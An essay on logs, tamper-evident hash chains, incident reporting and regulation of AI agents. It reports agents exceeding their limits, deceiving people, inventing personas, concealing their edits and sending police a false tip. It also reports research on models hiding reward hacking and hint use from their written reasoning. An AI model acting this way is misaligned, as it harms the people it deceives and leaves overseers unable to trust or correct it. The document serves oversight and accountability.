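All new cars in the EU have needed an event data recorder since July 2024. It saves the speed, braking and seat-belt status in the few seconds around a crash. It typically covers five seconds before impact, which would have been too short in Tempe, where Uber's automated driving system first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. Such a recorder also wouldn't have shown the system repeatedly changing its classification of her. The NTSB could reconstruct this because the experimental system kept its own detailed records. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator adopted a rule that lengthens the recording before a crash from five seconds to 20.

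A conventional recorder also doesn't show whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, therefore requires another device that records whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. German law requires such data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

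These entries can show who was in control, but not why the software drove as it did. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for one mandatory black box standard for driverless cars, which would also cover the cars' internal decisions. With a common format, investigators would not have to learn each manufacturer's system or rely on the manufacturer to interpret it.

### What an AI agent's log should hold

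An AI agent has no wheel angles or battery level worth recording. An investigator needs other information, shown here for the shop's refund agent.

| Field | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's message and every document the agent read | Whether hidden instructions misled the agent |
| Model version and settings | The exact version, not just the product's name | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
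| Instructions | The shop's standing orders to the agent that day | Whether the shop asked for the wrong thing |
| Tool calls with arguments | Refund $400 on order 1182 | What the agent tried to do |
| Results | The payment company accepted the refund | Whether the attempt took effect |
| Permissions in force | Staff must approve refunds over $100 | Whether a control failed or was never there |
| Human approvals | Who approved, what they saw and how long they took | Whether the approver could have known better |
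| Time and entry number | 14:02:07.3, entry 88,214 | What happened first |

A log that records only who approved an action is unfair to the approver. If a person had approved the delete command at PocketOS, such a log would make them look careless. A copy of the request would show that they saw only a code for the database.

A single missing field can make the cause impossible to determine. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $400 without approval. The log contains the customer's message, the model version, the instructions, the tool call, the result and the time. It shows no approval, but it also doesn't record the permissions in force. Two explanations fit:

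- At 9:00 an employee raised the approval threshold to $500 to clear a backlog, and at 17:00 put it back to $100. The agent acted within its permissions.
- The threshold was $100 all day, and the software that should have held the payment failed.

The log entries would be identical whether an employee changed the approval threshold or the software failed to enforce it. Checking the current threshold doesn't help, because it is $100 either way. If an employee changed the setting, the shop needs a rule about who may do so. If the software failed, the shop should switch the agent off at once, because the next $4,000 refund might go through too. The shop can't tell from this log which happened, but it could if the entry had one more field, "approval threshold: $500".

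ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, says developers cannot fully know what is worth recording until the system is running. It would be sensible to ask after each incident which missing log field would have shortened the investigation, and then add it.

Storing an AI agent's log in a separate account protects it much as an armoured case would. A log kept on the same volume as PocketOS's database would have disappeared along with the backups. The agent's credentials should let it add entries but not change or delete them, much like the one-way flow in the robot standard.

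The record of what an agent did may also be split among several companies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that one company can supply the model and another can build the agent on it, with different legal duties. If the agent buys something, the shop and the payment company may each hold another part of the record. The companies can combine these parts only if every request carries an identifier that all of them record and their clocks are synchronized.

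### Which event came first

Suppose a manager approves the $400 refund at 14:02:08 by the shop's clock, and the money leaves at 14:02:07 by the payment company's clock. If the clocks could be two seconds apart, nobody can tell from these times whether the agent waited for approval.

Winfield and colleagues' draft standard records both the robot's time and the recorder's time in case they differ. Its sample log accidentally shows how timestamps can mislead. A user tells the robot to halt at 08:40:27.1, and a later command to run again has the same timestamp, even though it sits between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is presumably a copying error, but an investigator who sorted the entries by time would find the robot receiving opposite orders at the same moment. Consecutive entry numbers show the true order, at least within one log.

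Financial regulators have gone furthest in making different organisations' logs comparable. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) requires exchanges and trading firms to synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time. They must also be able to identify exactly where their systems apply each timestamp, and check their compliance at least once a year. These rules replaced an earlier set on 2 March 2026 (A&O Shearman, *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*, 2025).

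The required accuracy depends on the speed of trading. According to the European Commission's annexes to the regulation, a high-frequency trading firm's clock may be off by at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), and its timestamps must record time in steps of 0.1 microseconds or smaller. For trades agreed by voice, both limits are one second.

Even the strict rule allows one firm's clock to be 100 microseconds fast and another's to be 100 microseconds slow, a difference of 200 microseconds. The most common races between trading firms last 5 to 10 microseconds, so the firms' own timestamps could not show who acted first. The exchange can tell because it records both orders with one clock.

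AI agents rarely need such precision. Most of their actions take seconds, and clocks that agree to within a few milliseconds would be accurate enough to settle the question about the manager's approval. Ordinary internet time services can usually provide that accuracy.

### Proving that nobody has changed the log

The people who keep a log may have reasons to alter it. A hash chain makes alterations detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, and each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

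h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its code, and H is the hash function. A toy version computes each new code by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the refund in dollars, and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from zero. An employee later changes the $80 refund to $30.

| Entry | Original refund | Original code | Altered refund | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
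| 1 | $12 | 12 | $12 | 12 |
| 2 | $80 | 64 | $30 | 14 |
| 3 | $45 | 93 | $45 | 43 |

The change alters the code of every later entry. If the shop's insurer received the code 93 on the day, it can recalculate the chain, get 43, and know that somebody has changed the log.

The toy function is easy to cheat. If the employee also changes the last refund from $45 to $95, the final code is 93 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a compensating change.

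The copy held by an outsider is essential because someone who controls the entire log can change an entry and recalculate all the codes after it, leaving a consistent chain. Sending the latest code to an outsider every hour prevents this for entries up to that point, but not for later ones. A year of hourly SHA-256 codes, at 32 bytes each, takes up only about 280 kB, and the outsider learns nothing useful about the shop's customers from them.

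A hash chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since the outsider received the code. It doesn't prove that the system recorded every event or that the entries were true when written. If the agent makes a payment through a route that bypasses the logging software, the payment will be missing from the log, but the chain will still be intact. If faulty software logs a $400 refund as $40, the chain will preserve the error.

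To catch these problems, the shop has to compare its log with records someone else made. The payment company's monthly statement would show both the missing payment and the wrong amount.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (current text in European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help monitor the system after it goes on sale, and help deployers monitor its operation.

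Only one use has a minimum list of contents. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must be able to record:

- when each use began and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result.

The provider of an AI agent that screens job applications gets no such list, so it must decide which events are relevant and could easily leave out the permissions in force. These duties wouldn't normally apply to the refund agent because it isn't high-risk.

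Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* explains. The duty covers only logs under the providers' control, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change the period. Financial institutions keep their logs with the other documents that financial law requires, according to the Future of Life Institute. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, also lists this minimum.

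Six months is a short time to keep logs when harm takes time to notice. A rejected applicant who learns after seven months that the system turned away nearly everyone over 50 may find the evidence gone. High-frequency trading firms in the EU must keep order records for five years. Providers of hiring systems should probably keep logs for at least as long as an applicant has to bring a claim.

The Act's logging duties begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, along with its other postponed high-risk rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The standards that should fill in the detail are unfinished. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it at that stage. Its European companion, which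 is meant to give providers a presumption of conformity, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave providers of hiring systems about six months to adapt.

The international draft would have systems create log entries during normal operation, when automated monitoring finds something such as an attack or a drop in performance, and when people intervene. Much of the logged information would concern errors. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with timestamps and user identities. This suits conventional software better than AI agents. At PocketOS, the delete command that did the harm worked as the host had designed it, with no error message. The draft also covers users' requests and their outcomes, which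 are likely to be more useful for agents.

### A terabyte a year

The organisation with 1,000 agents takes 60,000 actions an hour. If each log entry is 2 kB, about a page of text, the log grows by 120 MB an hour, or just over 1 TB a year. Storing a year's log costs about $300 a year at typical cloud prices. That log would contain 526 million entries, and reading them all would take as many people as reviewing every action live.

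The 2 kB figure assumes that the organisation stores each message or document once and has later entries refer to it. An agent typically rereads its working history before each action, and saving a 400 kB copy every time would bring the log to about 210 TB a year.

Random samples, like the shop's staged release, easily miss rare faults. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, staff who read 100 entries a day will see a harmful one about every 100 days. In that time, the agents will have taken more than 14,000 harmful actions.

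Software can search the whole log, which is most useful once somebody knows what to look for. After an incident like the one at PocketOS, an engineer could search the year's entries for every time an agent used a credential from a file unrelated to its task. The search might take minutes, provided the log records where each credential came from.

An AI model can look for less specific signs of trouble. At about 500 tokens (word fragments) an entry, the year's log comes to 263 billion tokens. A small model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read it all for about $26,000. But if it wrongly flagged one entry in 1,000, staff would face more than 1,400 false alarms a day. It would be better if the model ranked entries by how suspicious they look and staff read from the top for as long as they had time.

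A log can't stop a harmful action unless a person or another system acts on it in time. Knight Capital's 97 warning emails didn't help because nobody read them. A log can also trigger an automatic stop, for example one that pauses an agent after three refused payments in a row.

### The model's own explanation

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* expected a black box recorder to let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible for the robots it describes, which check their planned actions against explicit ethical rules. A language model's internal state is a vast set of numbers, and nobody can read from them exactly why the model made a decision.

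Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can leave out what influenced the action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving the supposed answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks to earn rewards for wrong answers. They did so almost every time, but in five of the six tasks their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

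Those models are old now, and the hints were simple enough for a model to use without working anything out in writing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found later in 2025 that written reasoning reveals much more when a task is too hard to do without reasoning in writing. So a complicated fraud would probably leave traces in the written reasoning, while a simple bias against some customers might leave none.

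Developers can also make logs less reliable through training. When OpenAI penalised a model in 2025 for writing that it intended to cheat, the model learned to leave out the intention and often kept cheating. A company that trains its agents to produce reasonable-looking logs could similarly end up with agents that misbehave and leave it out of their logs.

Explanations that a model writes after the event deserve even less trust. The agent at PocketOS wrote a confession after the deletion, but it could have written something equally convincing whatever the cause.

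Rerunning an agent gives better evidence of why it acted than its written reasoning does. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's file after reading an email that contained an odd sentence. Investigators load the same model version, instructions and inputs into a copy of the system. They run the agent 100 times, because its behaviour varies between runs, and it deletes the file in 40 of them. When they remove the sentence and run the agent another 100 times, it never deletes the file. The sentence clearly contributed to the deletion, even if the agent's written reasoning gave a different explanation.

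This works only if the log holds everything the agent received and the model still exists. Providers regularly withdraw old models, so a contract should give investigators access to a withdrawn version for at least as long as the deployer keeps the logs.

### Private data and reluctant owners

A log detailed enough for an investigation also contains information worth stealing. The robot standard provides for sound and pictures from inside somebody's home. The refund agent's log would hold customers' names, purchases and complaints. If it recorded every tool call in full, it might also contain working access tokens that anyone reading it could use. The software should replace each token with a code that identifies it but doesn't work as a password.

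Data protection law may require the shop to delete a customer's details, but deleting them from the chain would show up as a change. The shop can avoid this by keeping the details in a separate file, so that the chain holds only a hash of the details combined with a random number. When the shop deletes the details and the random number, the chain remains valid and nobody can work out the details from the hash. The shop loses that evidence, so it should first check that no investigation needs it.

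A log often belongs to the organisation it might incriminate. That organisation may disclose only the parts that help its case, as the robotaxi company Cruise did in its account of a 2023 collision. Airlines have less opportunity to do this because investigators take the flight recorders.

According to VDE, the international draft standard allows outsiders to receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion. These conditions are reasonable for a supplier or a consultant, but an accident investigator's permission should come from the law, because owners with something to hide are the least likely to grant it.

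An outsider who holds the hourly codes can tell whether a log is complete up to the last code. If the shop hands over a log with an afternoon missing, the remaining entries won't produce the right codes. The outsider still can't see what happened that afternoon, but the shop will have to explain the gap.

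## Reporting and investigating incidents

A log helps only after someone knows there is something to look for. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or could have. Several people have to act on an incident, one after another, before it changes how anyone runs the system.

| Step | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody knows that something went wrong | Nobody looks, or the victim can't tell whose system it was |
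| Triage | A short list, with the worst cases first | A reviewer dismisses a real problem as a false alarm |
| Report | A notice to a regulator and to those affected | The organisation fears a lawsuit and stays silent |
| Investigation | A sequence of events | Investigators depend on the organisation they are investigating |
| Finding | The causes, including those outside the machine | Investigators stop at the last person who touched it |
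| Correction | A changed rule, design or permission | The fix covers one team and leaves the others exposed |
| Check | Evidence that the fault hasn't come back | Nobody measures |

After an earlier loss, Knight Capital corrected the problem too narrowly, repairing one desk's system without checking the others.

### Investigations that don't assign blame

Aviation has the most developed version of this process. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first international rules for accident investigations in 1951, as Annex 13 to the treaty that governs civil aviation. Under Annex 13 an investigation has one purpose, preventing accidents, and investigators may not use it to apportion blame or liability. It works roughly as follows:

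1. The country where the accident happened opens an investigation, run by a body independent of the aviation regulator.
2. The countries that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives, who get access to the evidence.
3. The investigators send out a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year.
4. They can issue safety recommendations at any point. A country that receives one has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

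The rules also cover serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened.

Police and courts can still pursue the people responsible, but they do so separately. In the United States, people suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's final report as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual findings. The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash shows why this separation is useful. Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A criminal court needed to know little more than what she had done. The NTSB also found that Uber used one-person crews and that supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cars, both of which Uber could change.

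### Reports from people who made mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

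In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a programme for reporting safety incidents. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which cannot punish them. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and alert the FAA or an airport if the hazard is urgent. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt. It removes identifying details before adding a report to its public database.

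The receipt is valuable because the FAA will not fine or suspend someone who broke a rule and can prove they reported it, provided that:

- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime or accident
- the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years
- they reported within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still put the violation on record. It gives up the penalty in exchange for information it would otherwise never receive.

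NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

### What AI laws require

Three laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define mainly by whether training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table gives the RAISE Act as New York amended it in 2026.

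| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | Much the same as California |
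| Who reports | The provider | The frontier developer | The frontier developer |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority where it happened | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Counted from | Awareness of the incident | Discovery | Determining that it happened, or having good reason to believe so |

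Since August 2025, the EU has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports.

These laws were written mainly for disasters. With small exceptions, such as California's clause on deception, they require a report only after someone has been harmed. Under rules like these, the United crew that missed the mountain would not have had to report it. Two incidents from July 2026 also caused little or no known damage, and none of the three laws would clearly have required anyone to report them.

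### Three days in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July it ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it normally did.

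In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Seventeen were by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

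SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that the maintainer refused the code because of a warning from Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent then tried to discredit him from a second account.

The first of these actions took place on 25 July. AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious submission, and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then searched all 122 runs with software and by hand. It also told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with GitHub to clean up and notify the users involved. AISI found no resulting harm and published its account on 4 August.

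Its explanation covers more than the model:

- The agent kept looking for a way to finish a hard task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people.
- In some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave the open internet and real people alone. AISI had not thought it necessary.
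- AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough.
- No monitor was watching the evaluation itself as it ran.

This is close to what Annex 13 sets out, except that AISI was investigating itself. AISI said it would also seek an outside review from the evaluators at METR. It has promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution.

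In August AISI could not yet say how far the agent had believed that everyone it met was part of the exercise. The investigation continued for months, and on 23 October AISI published a second report alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. An experiment on a separate incident gives some reason to doubt that such a belief explains the agent's actions, though that would be the most reassuring explanation. When Anthropic altered the transcript of another security test to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

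Human review worked here, as AISI acknowledges, but AISI also says the margin was narrow in several cases. The maintainer had two advantages that many supervisors lack. The code could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval, and a stranger had bothered to look at it.

### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved killing. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page about the case, but the page contained no description and the model had seen nobody.

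Anthropic had set up an automated process in which its Claude model invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's account at length, reports that the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

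Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, shut down the process and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, though its own note gives 8 October as the date it shared the finding. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had known nothing about the tip. They searched their records and found it marked as spam, so no detective had spent time on it. They still called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

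Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the incidents public on 9 October and sorts them into four categories. Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

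Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. This explanation also fits the AISI case, but not the police tip, where the model faced no obstacle and Anthropic suggests it was producing example content. The simpler cause is that someone ran an automated process on random live websites with an incomplete list of forbidden actions, when a list of permitted actions would have been safer.

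Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in a test. This was a proper check, but the engineers already knew the cases, so it was easier to pass than a test using incidents they had never seen.

### When nobody is aware

| | AISI test | Philadelphia tip |
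|---|---|---|
| First action | 25 July | 18 July |
| The organisation found out | 28 July | 28 September |
| The public found out | 4 August | 9 October |
| From action to knowledge | 3 days | 72 days |
| From knowledge to publication | 7 days | 11 days |

A machine can submit a form in seconds, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for 72 days. The call to the police came nine days later, 81 days after the tip.

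The legal deadlines apply only to the other nine days. If California's 15-day rule had applied, Anthropic would have had until 13 October, so its call would have been early. A 72-hour rule would have brought the call forward to 1 October, saving six of the 81 days. Shorter deadlines are still worth having when a danger is ongoing, but they do not reduce the longer delay.

Anthropic's method of checking its tests probably contributed to the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, using software and after the fact. The post announced wider monitoring on 31 August, but the police tip went undiscovered for another four weeks.

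A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can also reward companies for not looking. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents a year. One searches its logs every day, finds 18 incidents and reports them all on time. The other reads a 5% sample of its logs, finds one incident and reports it on time. Both met every deadline, but the second company appears 18 times safer because it reported only one incident.

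The simplest fix is to adopt the phrase "should have known" from the FAA's rule. A regulator could define what a competent developer is expected to notice, and start the reporting clock when such a developer would have noticed it. New York's wording, which starts the clock at a reasonable belief, is a small step in that direction, but a company that never looks for incidents won't form that belief. Lawmakers could therefore add a duty to search. A cheap model can read the logs, so cost is not a good reason to skip the search. A weekly search would have found the Philadelphia tip by 25 July, if the model had flagged it as a problem.

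Each report should give the date the incident happened and the date the organisation found out. The gap between them is especially useful because it shows how long the incident went unnoticed. Auditors could measure this delay directly by planting harmless incidents and timing how long staff take to find them.

For dangerous activity, even a week is too long. OpenAI and Anthropic have designed controls that can stop such activity even if people respond slowly. OpenAI has introduced monitoring that aims to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspected escape from a test environment before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

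Outsiders sometimes notice an incident before the operator does. Someone challenged the malicious code in public while AISI's agent was still running, probably before AISI had noticed anything. But the agent was using invented names, so nobody could have known to contact AISI. Nor could the Philadelphia police have identified an operator from an anonymous form. If agents had to carry an identifier traceable to their operator, victims could help detect incidents. An agent willing to invent people might not disclose its identifier, so the operator's network would have to attach it.

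### What public databases can show

Several organisations collect AI incidents from news reports and public submissions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the AISI case. It names the models, summarises what happened and dates the start to 26 July, a day later than AISI does.

Incident counts can also be arbitrary, because the same events can be counted correctly in different ways. The database entry records one incident, AISI found misconduct in ten runs, and those runs contained 19 separate actions. Anyone comparing years or companies needs to know whether a database counts incidents, runs or actions.

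The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and summarise news stories. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is listed under 1 September, although the events took place between April and July, so a chart of entries by month would count them in September. The AI-written summary also mentions "a temporary halt in AI training", though Anthropic had paused only its higher-risk training environments.

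News reports can introduce further errors. The Straits Times, in a story from the agency AFP, lists the White House among the organisations affected by Claude's actions, but Anthropic says that it briefed the White House. A database that relied on the AFP story would have wrongly recorded a breach there.

Databases like these are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen. A company planning to let an agent fill in web forms can search them, find the Philadelphia case and change the agent's instructions. But they are poor evidence of how often failures happen or whether the problem is getting worse, because their counts depend on what journalists cover and companies admit.

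### Rates need a measure of use

If reported incidents rise from 200 to 600 in a year while agents take five times as many actions, the number of reported incidents per action has fallen by 40%. Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation, because companies don't have to publish how many actions their agents take.

AISI could, since it knew how many times it had run each model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
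|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

This is much more informative than "19 actions", but the numbers are small, and the runs weren't independent because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The numbers also come from a hard hacking task with safeguards off, so readers can infer little from them about an agent that pays refunds.

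As a start, regulators could ask for the total number of actions AI agents took, along with each year's incident reports. The total would preferably be split by what each agent had permission to do, since a million database searches carry less risk than a thousand payments.

If two groups look for incidents separately, comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many go unreported. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 60 incidents, complaints from outsiders reveal 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The company has found 12 of the outsiders' 40, or 30%. If it finds the same share of all incidents, the total is about 200, of which 112 are on neither list. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent, and they probably aren't, because a spectacular incident is likely to appear on both. The true total would then be higher than 200.

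### Why organisations keep quiet

A company that reports an incident gives evidence to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, and may suffer for its candour. Anthropic was criticised for days over a tip that no detective read. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. If the press had not asked, Google would have looked better than Anthropic that autumn.

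Protection from punishment increases reporting. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that gave aviation staff confidentiality and immunity when they reported their own mistakes. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and about 980 in the first year after. The number of actual incidents can't have grown 65-fold in that time, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the kinds of events that people previously didn't report.

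It is less clear that offering leniency in exchange for reports suits AI companies. A pilot gains nothing from an honest mistake and may die from the next one, whereas a company saves money by monitoring less, and other people may bear the consequences. Broad immunity would let the company avoid penalties just by filing a report. It would make more sense to copy the FAA's limits by protecting the employee who reports, reducing the company's penalty for near misses that it reports promptly, and offering no leniency for deliberate violations or for incidents that hurt someone. Victims should keep their right to compensation in every case.

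California has adopted part of this. It exempts incident reports from its public records law, protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The state learns more than the public does, which is reasonable if the summaries are detailed enough for other developers to act on.

United's warning about the mountain never reached TWA, but one AI developer's disclosure has led another to act. Anthropic says it began its July search for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and the search found three cases, previously unknown to Anthropic, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. This is only one example, but it is direct evidence that disclosure between competitors can work.

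### Many reports, few investigators

A successful reporting system can produce far more reports than an agency can investigate. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 reports a year and has ten investigators, each of whom needs two months for a full investigation. Together they can investigate 60 reports a year, or 0.3% of the total.

Reading a report takes much less time than investigating it. Two full-time staff could read all 20,000 reports, at ten minutes each, and group those that describe the same fault. If forty shops report that their refund agents began overpaying on the same day, the agency needs only one investigation, probably at the company that supplied the model. The agency should also investigate a few ordinary reports chosen at random, because readers may not recognise every serious incident.

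Tired reviewers, like any others, can dismiss reports of real problems. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Institutions could also have a second person review a sample of dismissed reports to estimate how many real problems the first reviewer dismissed.

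It is harder to decide who should investigate an incident than how many people should. AISI and Anthropic were both unusually open, but each led the investigation of its own incident, chose what to publish and decided when the investigation was complete. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told TechCrunch that Anthropic's voluntary disclosure was encouraging but underlined the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". METR can review only what a company agrees to show it, whereas the NTSB can demand evidence and decide when it has seen enough.

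## What road traffic regulation offers as a model

Millions of people drive at speeds that can kill, and nobody approves each turn they make. The authorities control drivers almost entirely through rules set beforehand and penalties imposed afterwards. People who want AI systems to act without case-by-case approval often cite road traffic regulation as proof that this can work.

An ordinary car has a live supervisor, the driver, who watches the road and can brake. Much of traffic law exists to make sure that this person is competent, sober and careful. An AI agent working unattended has no such supervisor, so traffic regulation is a good model only if its other controls still work without a driver.

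| On the road | What it does | Nearest counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Checks a type of car against safety standards | Partial: the EU will require assessments of high-risk systems from December 2027, mostly by the providers themselves |
| Driving licence | Tests a person, and a court can take it away | None: nobody needs a licence to run an agent |
| Rules of the road | Tell everyone who gives way | Partial: laws on fraud and hacking bind the people who run agents, but agents share no rules for dealing with one another |
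| Speed limits | Make crashes less violent and leave time to react | Partial: rate limits and spending caps, which most organisations choose for themselves |
| Signals | Tell everyone when to stop | Weak: a website can post a file asking automated visitors to avoid certain pages, but they can ignore it |
| Police checks | Sample drivers, whom number plates identify | None: companies sample their own logs, and agents carry no number plate |
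| Compulsory insurance | Guarantees money for victims and charges risky drivers more | None: cover is optional, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI |
| Liability | Makes careless drivers pay | Partial: ordinary negligence law applies, and new EU product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026 |

AI agents have no equivalent of the driving licence, and this may be the hardest gap to fill. A driving test is useful because the person who passes it will drive much the same way the next day. An agent can change overnight when its provider updates the model or its owner connects a new tool. A licence for an agent would therefore have to name the model version, the tools and the permitted uses, and would lapse when any of them changed materially.

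### The person with the red flag

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required at least three people to attend each self-propelled vehicle on the road, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses. It limited speeds to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, since there were hardly any cars.

The British Parliament gradually relaxed its rule that someone must walk ahead of a road locomotive. In 1878 it cut the required distance to 20 yards and dropped the general requirement for a flag. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from the rule and allowed them to travel at up to 14 mph, which the government promptly reduced to 12.

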